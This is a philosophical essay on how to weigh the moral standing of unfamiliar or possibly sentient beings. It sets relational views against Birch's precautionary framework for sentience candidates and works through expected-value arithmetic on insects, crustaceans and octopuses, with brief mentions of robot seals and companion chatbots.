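When we call a preference for red blood a bias, we assume that there is something about the aliens themselves that we can get right or wrong. The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh question this assumption in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2025). They say the usual way to decide who has moral standing (or moral status) is to choose a property that is sufficient for it, such as sentience, and then check whether a given being has that property. But they think that in practice we first come to treat some beings as important through our dealings with them, and afterwards "find" the properties that justify it. On their relational view, a being's status depends on its relation to us and how we respond to it.

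Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014), in *Facing Animals*, point out that pigs and dogs can both feel pain, but we eat pigs and treat dogs as members of the family. Parents on farms often forbid their children to name young animals that are going to slaughter, because it is hard to eat an animal that has a name. English speakers also call the meat "pork" instead of "pig". Location matters too, since a dog lives in the house, while a worker on an industrial farm has little chance to get to know any one animal.

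This seems partly right as a description of how people judge. It fits the suspicion that some participants in the fire experiments made their choice first and then adjusted their ratings. But beliefs about a being's properties do sometimes come first. The participants had no relationship with any of the aliens, yet one sentence about shades of red made them more willing to save a species.

The psychology also leaves the moral question open. The custom of not naming pigs helps explain how people manage to kill them, but it doesn't show that an unnamed pig matters less. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel need a further argument, and they offer two. One is that we can never observe another being's suffering, so the usual approach relies on observations we cannot make. They borrow Kant's idea that we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. But something can be hidden from us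 without being our creation. Nagel imagines Martians who cannot form any idea of human experience, yet humans still have that experience.

Their other argument is that philosophers such as Singer start from human suffering and then look for something similar in animals, which makes humans the standard for judging every other being. This is a fair criticism of some methods, such as scoring animals on a list of traits that humans are assumed to have in full. It is less fair to Singer's principle, which would protect a creature even if its suffering were nothing like ours. The relational view may be more vulnerable to this criticism. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, objects that if a being's standing comes from how humans perceive and treat it, the view still puts humans at the centre, and what happens inside the being hardly matters.

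### Levinas and the face of the other

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel take much of their approach from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Levinas thought that another person makes a moral demand on me before I have worked out what they are. Their "face" interrupts my absorption in myself and requires an answer. They make this demand as someone I can't reduce to my own ideas, not as someone who resembles me. If Levinas is right, we can owe an octopus something even if we can't imagine its experience.

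Levinas was unsure whether an animal such as a snake could have a face. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think that nothing in his account rules it out. They follow the philosopher Matthew Calarco, who argues that because we don't know where faces begin and end, we must stay open to the possibility "that anything might take on a face".

This view doesn't seem to give stranger beings a stronger claim. For Levinas, my neighbour is as much an other as a visitor from another galaxy, since I can't reduce either of them to what I think about them. If unfamiliarity itself added to a claim, we would owe our friends less as we got to know them. On Levinas's view, a strange being doesn't have to be like us to count morally. Singer doesn't require likeness either, but he does require a capacity for suffering or enjoyment. Without such a requirement, it is hard to see why a snake might have a face in Levinas's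 sense and a stone could not. Calarco can reply that we should keep an open mind about stones too. That may be a good attitude, but it doesn't much help someone who has to choose what to rescue from a fire.

### Hunters, gods and robots

In *Animals, Robots, Gods*, the anthropologist Webb Keane gives examples of people who deal ethically with very strange beings without first settling what those beings feel. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews the book. Keane writes that traditional hunters relate to their prey as they would to humans with whom they had an ethical relationship. He thinks Shinto, in which spirits can inhabit all sorts of things, weakens the distinction between robots and living beings. In Taiwan, pop culture fans have applied traditions meant for carved gods to dolls, robots and computer animations.

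Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find many of Keane's generalisations weakly supported. For instance, he bases a claim about how Americans see babies on life support largely on the attitude of one nurse. Even so, a few well-documented cases would show that people can take very unfamiliar beings into their moral lives. The responses of the English-speaking volunteers in the fire experiments may reflect their own culture more than human nature.

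It is less clear what these practices do for the beings themselves. A hunter may apologise to a deer, thank it and observe strict rules about its bones, but the deer still dies. A doll receives offerings it presumably can't enjoy. Keane thinks cultures should differ in how they draw these boundaries, and he is wary of reformers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a culture can thrive by its own standards and still wrong some of the beings in it, including animals, women and minorities. They think we also have to ask whether a cow or an insect really feels pleasure and pain. If we discovered that many more creatures have these feelings than we had thought, we might have to change customs that suit us well.

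### Creatures that nobody warms to

Suppose a mine drains its waste into a flooded cave. Pale, eyeless creatures live there, and the waste causes them severe pain. They are silent and do not writhe, and the few people who have seen one were disgusted. Nobody has given them a name. If moral standing depends on relationships, these creatures seem to have no standing, and the mine's operators do them no wrong.

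Sætra notes that critics have long made a similar complaint about care ethics, which bases duties on caring relationships and has trouble explaining what we owe strangers. He illustrates the problem with Paro, a robot seal. If only actual relationships count, someone who grows fond of one Paro has duties to that one and none to the others. If potential relationships also count, every Paro qualifies, but its standing then depends on what Paros are like, which brings back the properties approach. The cave creatures have a weak claim at best under either version, since people have no bond with them and would find it hard to form one.

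Defenders of the relational view can reply that a relationship does not require affection. The demand that Levinas describes can come from a stranger, an enemy or something repulsive. This would protect the cave creatures from our disgust, but only once somebody had met them. Calarco's advice to stay open suggests that the mine's owners should go and look before they drain anything. That seems right, but the obvious reason is that something in the cave may already be suffering, whether or not anyone ever encounters it.

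Another reply is that moral status is set by a community, not by each person's feelings. Coeckelbergh argues that once a community's language and practices have established a status, it is a social fact that individuals cannot change at will. A law that protects all octopuses also protects an octopus that everyone dislikes. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use this argument to answer the charge that on their view anything goes. However, exclusion can be a social fact too. *Facing Animals* itself describes how Odysseus came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls, whom his society counted as property. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to be able to condemn that kind of exclusion. They endorse the idea that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them, but while the slave girls could at least have demanded a part in that process, the cave creatures can't demand anything.

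Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also deny that they meant to do without properties. A being's properties still count, they say, but as they appear to us within a relationship. This lets them take account of a dog's whimper, but it doesn't help a creature whose distress never appears to us. It would be odd to think that a rat's fear began to matter only when researchers shifted its calls into the range of human hearing.

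A relational view can also include too much. Sætra mentions the film *Cast Away*, in which a stranded man befriends a volleyball. A relational view can probably exclude the ball, because one man's attachment is not a social fact. The case is harder when millions of people become attached to something designed to attract them by copying human signs of feeling. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that our ways of relating to others are often mistaken, and that we therefore need a further basis for deciding which relationships really involve a being with moral status. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, goes further and finds the whole relational turn unmotivated.

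People's attachments can matter a great deal even when they don't give the other party any moral status. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, ask what obligations arise from people's bonds with AI systems, whether or not the systems are conscious. One of their cases is Replika, a companion app whose users' mental health worsened after the company changed its chatbots' personalities. The harm to users is a good reason to restrain the company, but it doesn't give the chatbots moral status.

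Relationships can also increase what we owe to a being that already has moral status. A keeper who takes an octopus from the sea has to feed it, though nobody has to feed the octopuses left there. Sætra describes a more modest relational ethics, in which actual dealings with a being create responsibilities towards it. We will often owe strange creatures fewer of these extra duties, because we have fewer dealings with them. But the mine's owners owe the cave creatures more than a passing diver does, because the owners put the waste there. This extra duty exists only because the waste can hurt the creatures, which it could do before anyone knew they were in the cave.

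## Acting under uncertainty: precaution and expected value

The owners of a mine like that one would probably not know whether anything in the cave could suffer, but their ignorance would not entitle them to go ahead. A demolition crew that hears knocking inside a condemned building should stop and look, even though the noise is probably a loose pipe. If the crew sets off the charges without checking, it is reckless even if the building turns out to be empty, because it had a duty to check once it heard the knocking.

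Doctors have made this kind of mistake with people. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained to her why she had a feeding tube. After she recovered enough to use a keyboard, she wrote that she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth.

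People often confuse the two main rules for such cases, expected value and precaution. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, whose essay on Keane also reviews Birch's book, separate them with arithmetic. A 1% chance of 1,000 units of harm is an expected harm of 10 units, so expected value justifies accepting one unit of harm to prevent it. A 1% chance of 500 units is an expected harm of only 5. Someone who accepts 10 units to prevent that is being precautionary in a stricter sense, because they accept a worse result on average to avoid the worst outcome. Expected value is enough to justify pain relief in Bainbridge's case, because even a small chance that she was in agony outweighed the cost.

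### Candidates for sentience

Birch told 80,000 Hours that "err on the side of caution" is too vague to be useful alone, since it could describe a tiny gesture or a dramatic change to our way of life. He proposes three principles to make it more definite:

1. We ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people fail to take proportionate precautions.
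2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause it to suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
3. Informed, inclusive and democratic processes should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit the decision periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears.

Birch thinks people with very different moral views can accept the first principle for their own reasons. A utilitarian will accept it because suffering is bad, and a follower of Kant because cruelty to animals damages our own character. The second principle extends the duty to doubtful cases. Without it, whether a cook was allowed to boil crabs alive would depend on whether the cook believed they feel pain. He considers this an obviously wrong way to handle uncertainty.

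For a being to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must make its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough for us to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. Sentience doesn't have to be likely, but being unable to rule it out isn't enough, because at present we can rule it out for almost nothing.

A being is an investigation priority if it falls short of this standard but could plausibly meet it after more research, and if human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions. Birch sorts animals as follows.

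| Sentience candidates | Investigation priorities |
|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates | Spiders |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Snails, slugs and other gastropods |
| Crabs, lobsters, crayfish and caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
| All adult insects | Insect larvae and nematode worms |

The entry for adult insects is the boldest. Scientists have studied learning and pain in only a few insect species, but every adult insect has a central complex, the structure that Barron and Klein compare to the vertebrate midbrain. Birch argues that we count all fish as candidates because they share midbrain mechanisms linked to sentience in a few species, so for consistency we should count all adult insects too. Larvae are not on the first list because their central complex is not fully developed. Birch calls this a delicate judgement, and says another panel of experts might reasonably move most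 insects, and also sharks and lampreys, to the second list.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some of Birch's investigation priorities might be just as sentient as his sentience candidates, only less studied. They also question his decision to exclude plants and bacteria. He considers the case for their sentience merely speculative, though some scientists think there is evidence for it, yet he takes seriously the theories that locate consciousness in the midbrain, which are also disputed. They suggest that he could use a sociological test, such as whether more than 20% of the relevant academics give a species more than a 20% chance of being sentient. This would be clearer, but an animal's protection would then depend on how many academics were interested in it.

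### Who decides what is proportionate

Calling an animal a sentience candidate does not settle what we should do about it. Birch imagines discovering that dust mites are sentience candidates and deciding, after proper discussion, that no precaution would be worth taking. He offers four tests for judging a proposed precaution, such as requiring restaurants to stun lobsters before boiling them.

The first test is permissibility in principle. A measure fails if it violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture, or departs too far from a society's shared moral values. A rule requiring stunning passes easily. The second test is adequacy. A measure is adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, reduces it as much as any permissible measure could. Whether stunning is adequate depends partly on how well the equipment works.

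The third test is reasonable necessity. If stunning were adequate, a ban on eating lobster would burden people more than the risk justified. The last test is consistency with how we treat comparable risks. Birch wrote in 2024 that slaughterhouse workers in England needed a certificate of competence to kill an animal, but anyone could order a live lobster online and kill it at home however they liked. Anyone defending this difference would need a reason other than habit.

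Birch wants experts to decide which beings are candidates, and panels of ordinary citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. Each panel would have at least 150 members chosen to represent the population, and would deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. Experts would explain how much each option was likely to reduce the risk. The panel would decide how much risk was acceptable and what it was worth giving up to reduce it, because these are questions of value, and Birch thinks nobody has special authority on those. Elected representatives would then accept, amend or reject the panel's recommendations.

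Birch had doubts about such panels until he answered questions at public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. The members of the public deferred to experts about the science but often disagreed with them about values. This is encouraging, but it is one person's impression of a few meetings. The public also knows much more about farm animals than about the inner life of a squid.

### Crabs and lobsters in British law

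The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which followed a 2021 review led by Birch, covers cephalopods and decapods as well as vertebrates. It requires British policy-makers to have due regard to these animals' welfare, but places no duty on people who cook live lobsters. Separate 2015 regulations for England prohibit causing avoidable pain when killing an animal, and the relevant part includes invertebrates. In 2024, Birch thought live boiling was therefore arguably already illegal, but the law was too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely, so he wanted an explicit ban. Switzerland and New Zealand had by then prohibited boiling these animals without stunning them first.

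Evidence on killing methods shows how precautions can work without certainty. Fregin and Bickmeyer recorded intense activity in the nervous systems of crustaceans dropped into boiling water. It began at once and lasted well over a minute, sometimes two and a half. A commercial electric stunner produced seizure-like activity and left the animals unresponsive. When stunned crayfish were then put into boiling water, they still showed a nervous response, but it was much weaker.

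Nobody knows what the seizure-like state feels like, or whether the animals are unconscious after it. Birch concludes that people should take more than one precaution, stunning the animal and then quickly destroying its brain with a blade or spike before boiling it. If stunning fails, the animal suffers for perhaps ten seconds rather than two minutes.

He thinks an outright ban on octopus farming would be proportionate. Octopuses are usually solitary, attack one another when crowded, injure their soft skin easily, and sometimes eat their own arms under stress. A farm that gave each one a large, interesting tank of its own could not make money. Octopuses' differences from cows and chickens lead to a stricter rule here, but only because we know enough about octopuses to predict how farming would harm them.

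### Ten quintillion insects

Birch's tests don't involve adding up welfare across species. He thinks we have no good reason to prefer any one rule for comparing a dog's welfare with a human's, and that experts who chose a rule would be imposing their own values. Other philosophers are more willing to do such calculations, and their results for insects are startling.

There may be about 10¹⁹ insects alive, though Birch traced this figure to a 1995 publication that gave no source for it. Suppose insects have a 10% chance of being sentient and, if they are, each has one millionth of a human's capacity for welfare. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10¹², so insects would have the same expected capacity for welfare as a trillion humans, about 125 times the human population. The table shows how the result changes when we vary one input at a time.

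| Change | Human equivalents | Compared with 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹² | 125 times |
| Ten times fewer insects | 10¹¹ | 12.5 times |
| A 0.1% chance of sentience | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 times |
| A billionth of a human's capacity | 10⁹ | One eighth |
| A thousandth of a human's capacity | 10¹⁵ | 125,000 times |
| The same capacity as a human | 10¹⁸ | 125 million times |

Insects collectively outweigh humans unless their chance of sentience, multiplied by their capacity relative to a human's, is below about one in a billion. Someone could reasonably believe that it is, but few people have any basis for distinguishing a millionth of a human's capacity from a billionth, and that choice determines whether insects outweigh humans. Rethink Priorities' placeholder for the black soldier fly, 0.01 with the chance of sentience already included, would make the insect total equivalent to 10¹⁷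 humans.

The last row of the table corresponds to what Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, calls the equal weight view. On this view, an ant's best possible life matters as much as an elephant's. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo's 2025 book *The Moral Circle* treats this view as possibly right.

Even a small chance that the equal weight view is right can account for most of the expected total. Suppose we are 99% confident that an insect has a millionth of a human's weight and give the equal weight view the remaining 1%. The expected total rises from 10¹² to about 10¹⁶ human equivalents, and nearly all of it comes from a view we think is almost certainly false. However, as with the octopus, the result depends on the unit. If we measure in insects, a human is worth about 990,000 of them on average, and the total stays at about 10¹² human equivalents. This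 ten-thousandfold difference seems a good reason not to decide anything solely by multiplying out a remote possibility about moral weight.

The sum of a trillion human equivalents is an expected value, based on a 10% chance of ten trillion and a 90% chance of none. It measures how much welfare insects could have. To act on it, we would also need to know whether their lives are good or bad and whether we can do anything about it. If an action is as likely to make insects worse off as better off by the same amount, its expected benefit to them is zero, however many there are.

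### The rebugnant conclusion and Pascal's bugging

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, takes this reasoning to its extreme. He assumes a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and pain. Derek Parfit had shown that such a view favours an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one if the enormous population has more total pleasure, which he called the repugnant conclusion. Sebo replaces the enormous human population with ants. On this view, if the ants would have more total pleasure than the humans, we should bring about the ants, other things being equal.

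A second problem arises with beings that are much less likely to be sentient. Sebo thinks the real test for utilitarians is a being whose chance of sentience is, say, one in a hundred million rather than one in ten. He adapts a story about a mugger who asks for $10 and promises to return with $20 tomorrow. You refuse, because the mugger is probably lying. The mugger keeps raising the offer, and if the promised sum grows faster than your confidence shrinks, under standard decision theory you should eventually hand over the money.

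The same problem arises with microbes, although no one is promising us anything. Suppose there are 10³⁰ microbes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a billionth of a human's capacity for welfare. Their expected total capacity for welfare equals that of 10¹² humans, the same as for the insects. Sebo calls this problem Pascal's bugging.

We could ignore any probability of sentience below some threshold, but it is hard to decide where to set it. If the threshold were one in a thousand, slight new evidence could take a species from no weight to a great deal. Small risks can also add up. If we ignored 10,000 kinds of creature because each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being sentient, there would be a 63% chance that we had ignored at least one sentient kind. In reality the chances are not independent, since one discovery about consciousness could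 settle thousands of cases together, but a threshold applied to each kind separately takes no account of the combined risk.

Sebo would rather accept both conclusions in theory than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to them. He suspects we find them absurd partly because we favour our own species and cannot grasp very large numbers. In practice, he thinks utilitarians have reasons to keep prioritizing humans for now. We know much more about how to help humans. Many insects produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early, so creating more insects might create more misery than pleasure. If humanity survives and learns more, it may also be able to help far more beings later.

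These are real reasons, but they make human priority depend on facts that could change. Sebo also notes that they can have strange implications. A warmer climate might favour small animals over large ones, in which case whether climate change is good or bad in the short term could depend mainly on whether insects' lives are worth living, which nobody knows.

### Caution in which direction

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution can support opposite policies, depending on which harm we most want to avoid. If it is hurting fish, we should restrict fishing on fairly weak evidence that fish feel pain, but if it is harming people who fish for a living, we should wait for strong evidence before restricting it.

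Birch replies that the two mistakes are not equally bad. When we treat sentient beings as if they felt nothing, we tend to do them terrible harm, while treating insentient beings as sentient usually just takes time and money. This is convincing when the precaution is stunning a lobster, but less so when it requires a large sacrifice. The critics imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. On the figures used above, the colony's expected capacity for welfare equals one human's. We have a reason to save the neighbour, who has far more years to lose, but an appeal to caution doesn't help us choose.

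The critics also appeal to liberty, citing John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. If a speculative harm were enough, they argue, people could use the principle to ban almost anything, including other people's religious worship. Mill's kind of caution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of Birch's book, similarly warns that attributing sentience too hastily will needlessly limit people's freedoms.

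Birch can reply that he has already allowed for this. In his framework, weak evidence is enough to start a discussion, but a restriction must still pass the test of reasonable necessity, where any harm to people counts against it. His critics accept that he might agree with much of what they say about liberty. They still disagree with him about who should have to prove their case when a panel cannot tell whether a precaution's benefits justify its harms. For a new kind of insect farm, Birch would put that burden on the company, which would need a licence and would have to pay for independent experts to write a welfare code if none existed. This seems fair when someone wants to start a profitable business that puts billions of animals at risk, but it would be harder to justify for a family that has always fished for food.

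Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's more fundamental objection is that human panels are likely to protect human interests. Birch would let a panel add members to speak for animals but would not require it to. If each species had seats in proportion to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its capacity for welfare, insects would have over a hundred representatives for each human one. The critics ask why such a panel would not consider it proportionate to raze London to prevent the deaths of all the insects and other animals that die there every year. They also imagine a visitor from space who knows our science and moral theories and has to balance the interests of everything on Earth that might be sentient. It is far from clear that the visitor would put humans first.

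Birch's first principle, a duty to avoid *causing* gratuitous suffering, provides part of the answer. Most insects live and die without human involvement, so counting every insect on Earth greatly overstates what the principle covers. A panel would also want evidence that insects would suffer less if London were gone, and there is none. Birch's first test would rule out killing Londoners but would less clearly rule out moving them, because a sufficiently important aim can override rights to a home. On moving them, he has to rely on the values that people share, which his critics suspect of bias.

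Birch defends this by saying that a society of humans has to start from where it is, and that people will have more confidence in a moral circle they have chosen to widen. That is a good argument about what makes a decision legitimate, but it doesn't show that the decision is right. Birch could accept this, since he offers a procedure for living together despite disagreement and doesn't claim that it will find the moral truth. So an animal that a panel neglects may still have a strong claim on us.

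Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Birch and Sebo both stop short of what their premises imply. They imagine a more radical Birch, who keeps the three principles, concludes that human panels are bound to violate them, and demotes humanity. Sebo foresees a time when humans might have to live mainly in the service of other beings. For now, he recommends policies that help both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming, and says we may meet our own needs first. The critics reply that if the interests of insects and fish far outweigh ours, this is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

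The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a slave owner knows how to stop harming his slaves, while we mostly do not know how to make an insect's life better. Sebo's points about what we can achieve are therefore a legitimate reason for moderation, though they do not excuse harms that we already know how to prevent. Birch does not regard his proposals as timid, and writes in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) that caution requires changes to current practice in many areas of human activity.

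The two critics disagree about what follows. One is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other is more inclined to reject any principle that implies this. Both find it suspiciously convenient to set a threshold of sophistication that only humans pass. If our richer minds give us priority over ants, a being with a much richer mind than ours could claim priority over us for the same reason.

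For most decisions, the two rules lead to much the same choice. Stunning a lobster is cheap and may prevent severe pain, so it passes Birch's tests and also has a high expected value. The rules diverge when an enormous number of creatures each have a tiny chance of suffering slightly. In such cases, expected value depends heavily on numbers we have more or less made up, which is a reason to trust it less. But Birch's framework makes little use of numbers, and it would be odd if a practice that harmed a trillion candidates were no more urgent than one that harmed a thousand. A panel could use the numbers as a rough guide to which problems to look at first, without using them to calculate exact trade-offs.

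### When nobody knows what would help

The less a creature resembles the animals we understand, the less we usually know about whether it suffers, how much, and from what. We can still have a clear precaution to take when we don't know whether or how much it suffers, but often we don't have one when we don't know what causes the suffering. Birch gave 80,000 Hours the example of someone who says that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is fine on Wednesdays. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing on Tuesdays, but we have no evidence that washing on a different day would spare them pain.

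Pesticides are a more serious case. By one estimate that Birch cites, about 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. These chemicals often kill slowly, yet a farmer who wanted to choose the most humane one would find almost no research to guide the choice.

In such cases it can be worth paying for research even when no precaution is yet worth taking. Suppose a farm can kill its fly larvae by freezing or by shredding. If larvae feel pain, one method causes each larva 10 units of it and the other causes 2, but we have no idea which. The expected pain is then 6 units either way, so we have no reason to make the farm switch. A study that identified the better method would let the farm reduce this to 2. Even if there is only a 10% chance that larvae are sentient, the study would prevent an expected 0.4 units of pain per larva, which adds up to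 a large total on a farm that kills a great many larvae.

Birch keeps investigation priorities separate from candidates, and does not call a creature a candidate merely because we know so little about it, because a guess about what helps could make things worse. But this means a very strange animal may wait a long time for protection simply because nobody has studied it. His proposal that companies should fund the research before they get a licence would shorten the wait for farmed species, but would do less for wild ones.

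The creatures in the cave are wild, and so unfamiliar that we don't know whether they would prefer the water warmer, cleaner or darker. Any attempt to improve their lives would be a guess. The mine's owners could still hold back the waste while someone studied the cave. That precaution requires much less knowledge of what the creatures like, because they were living there before the draining began.
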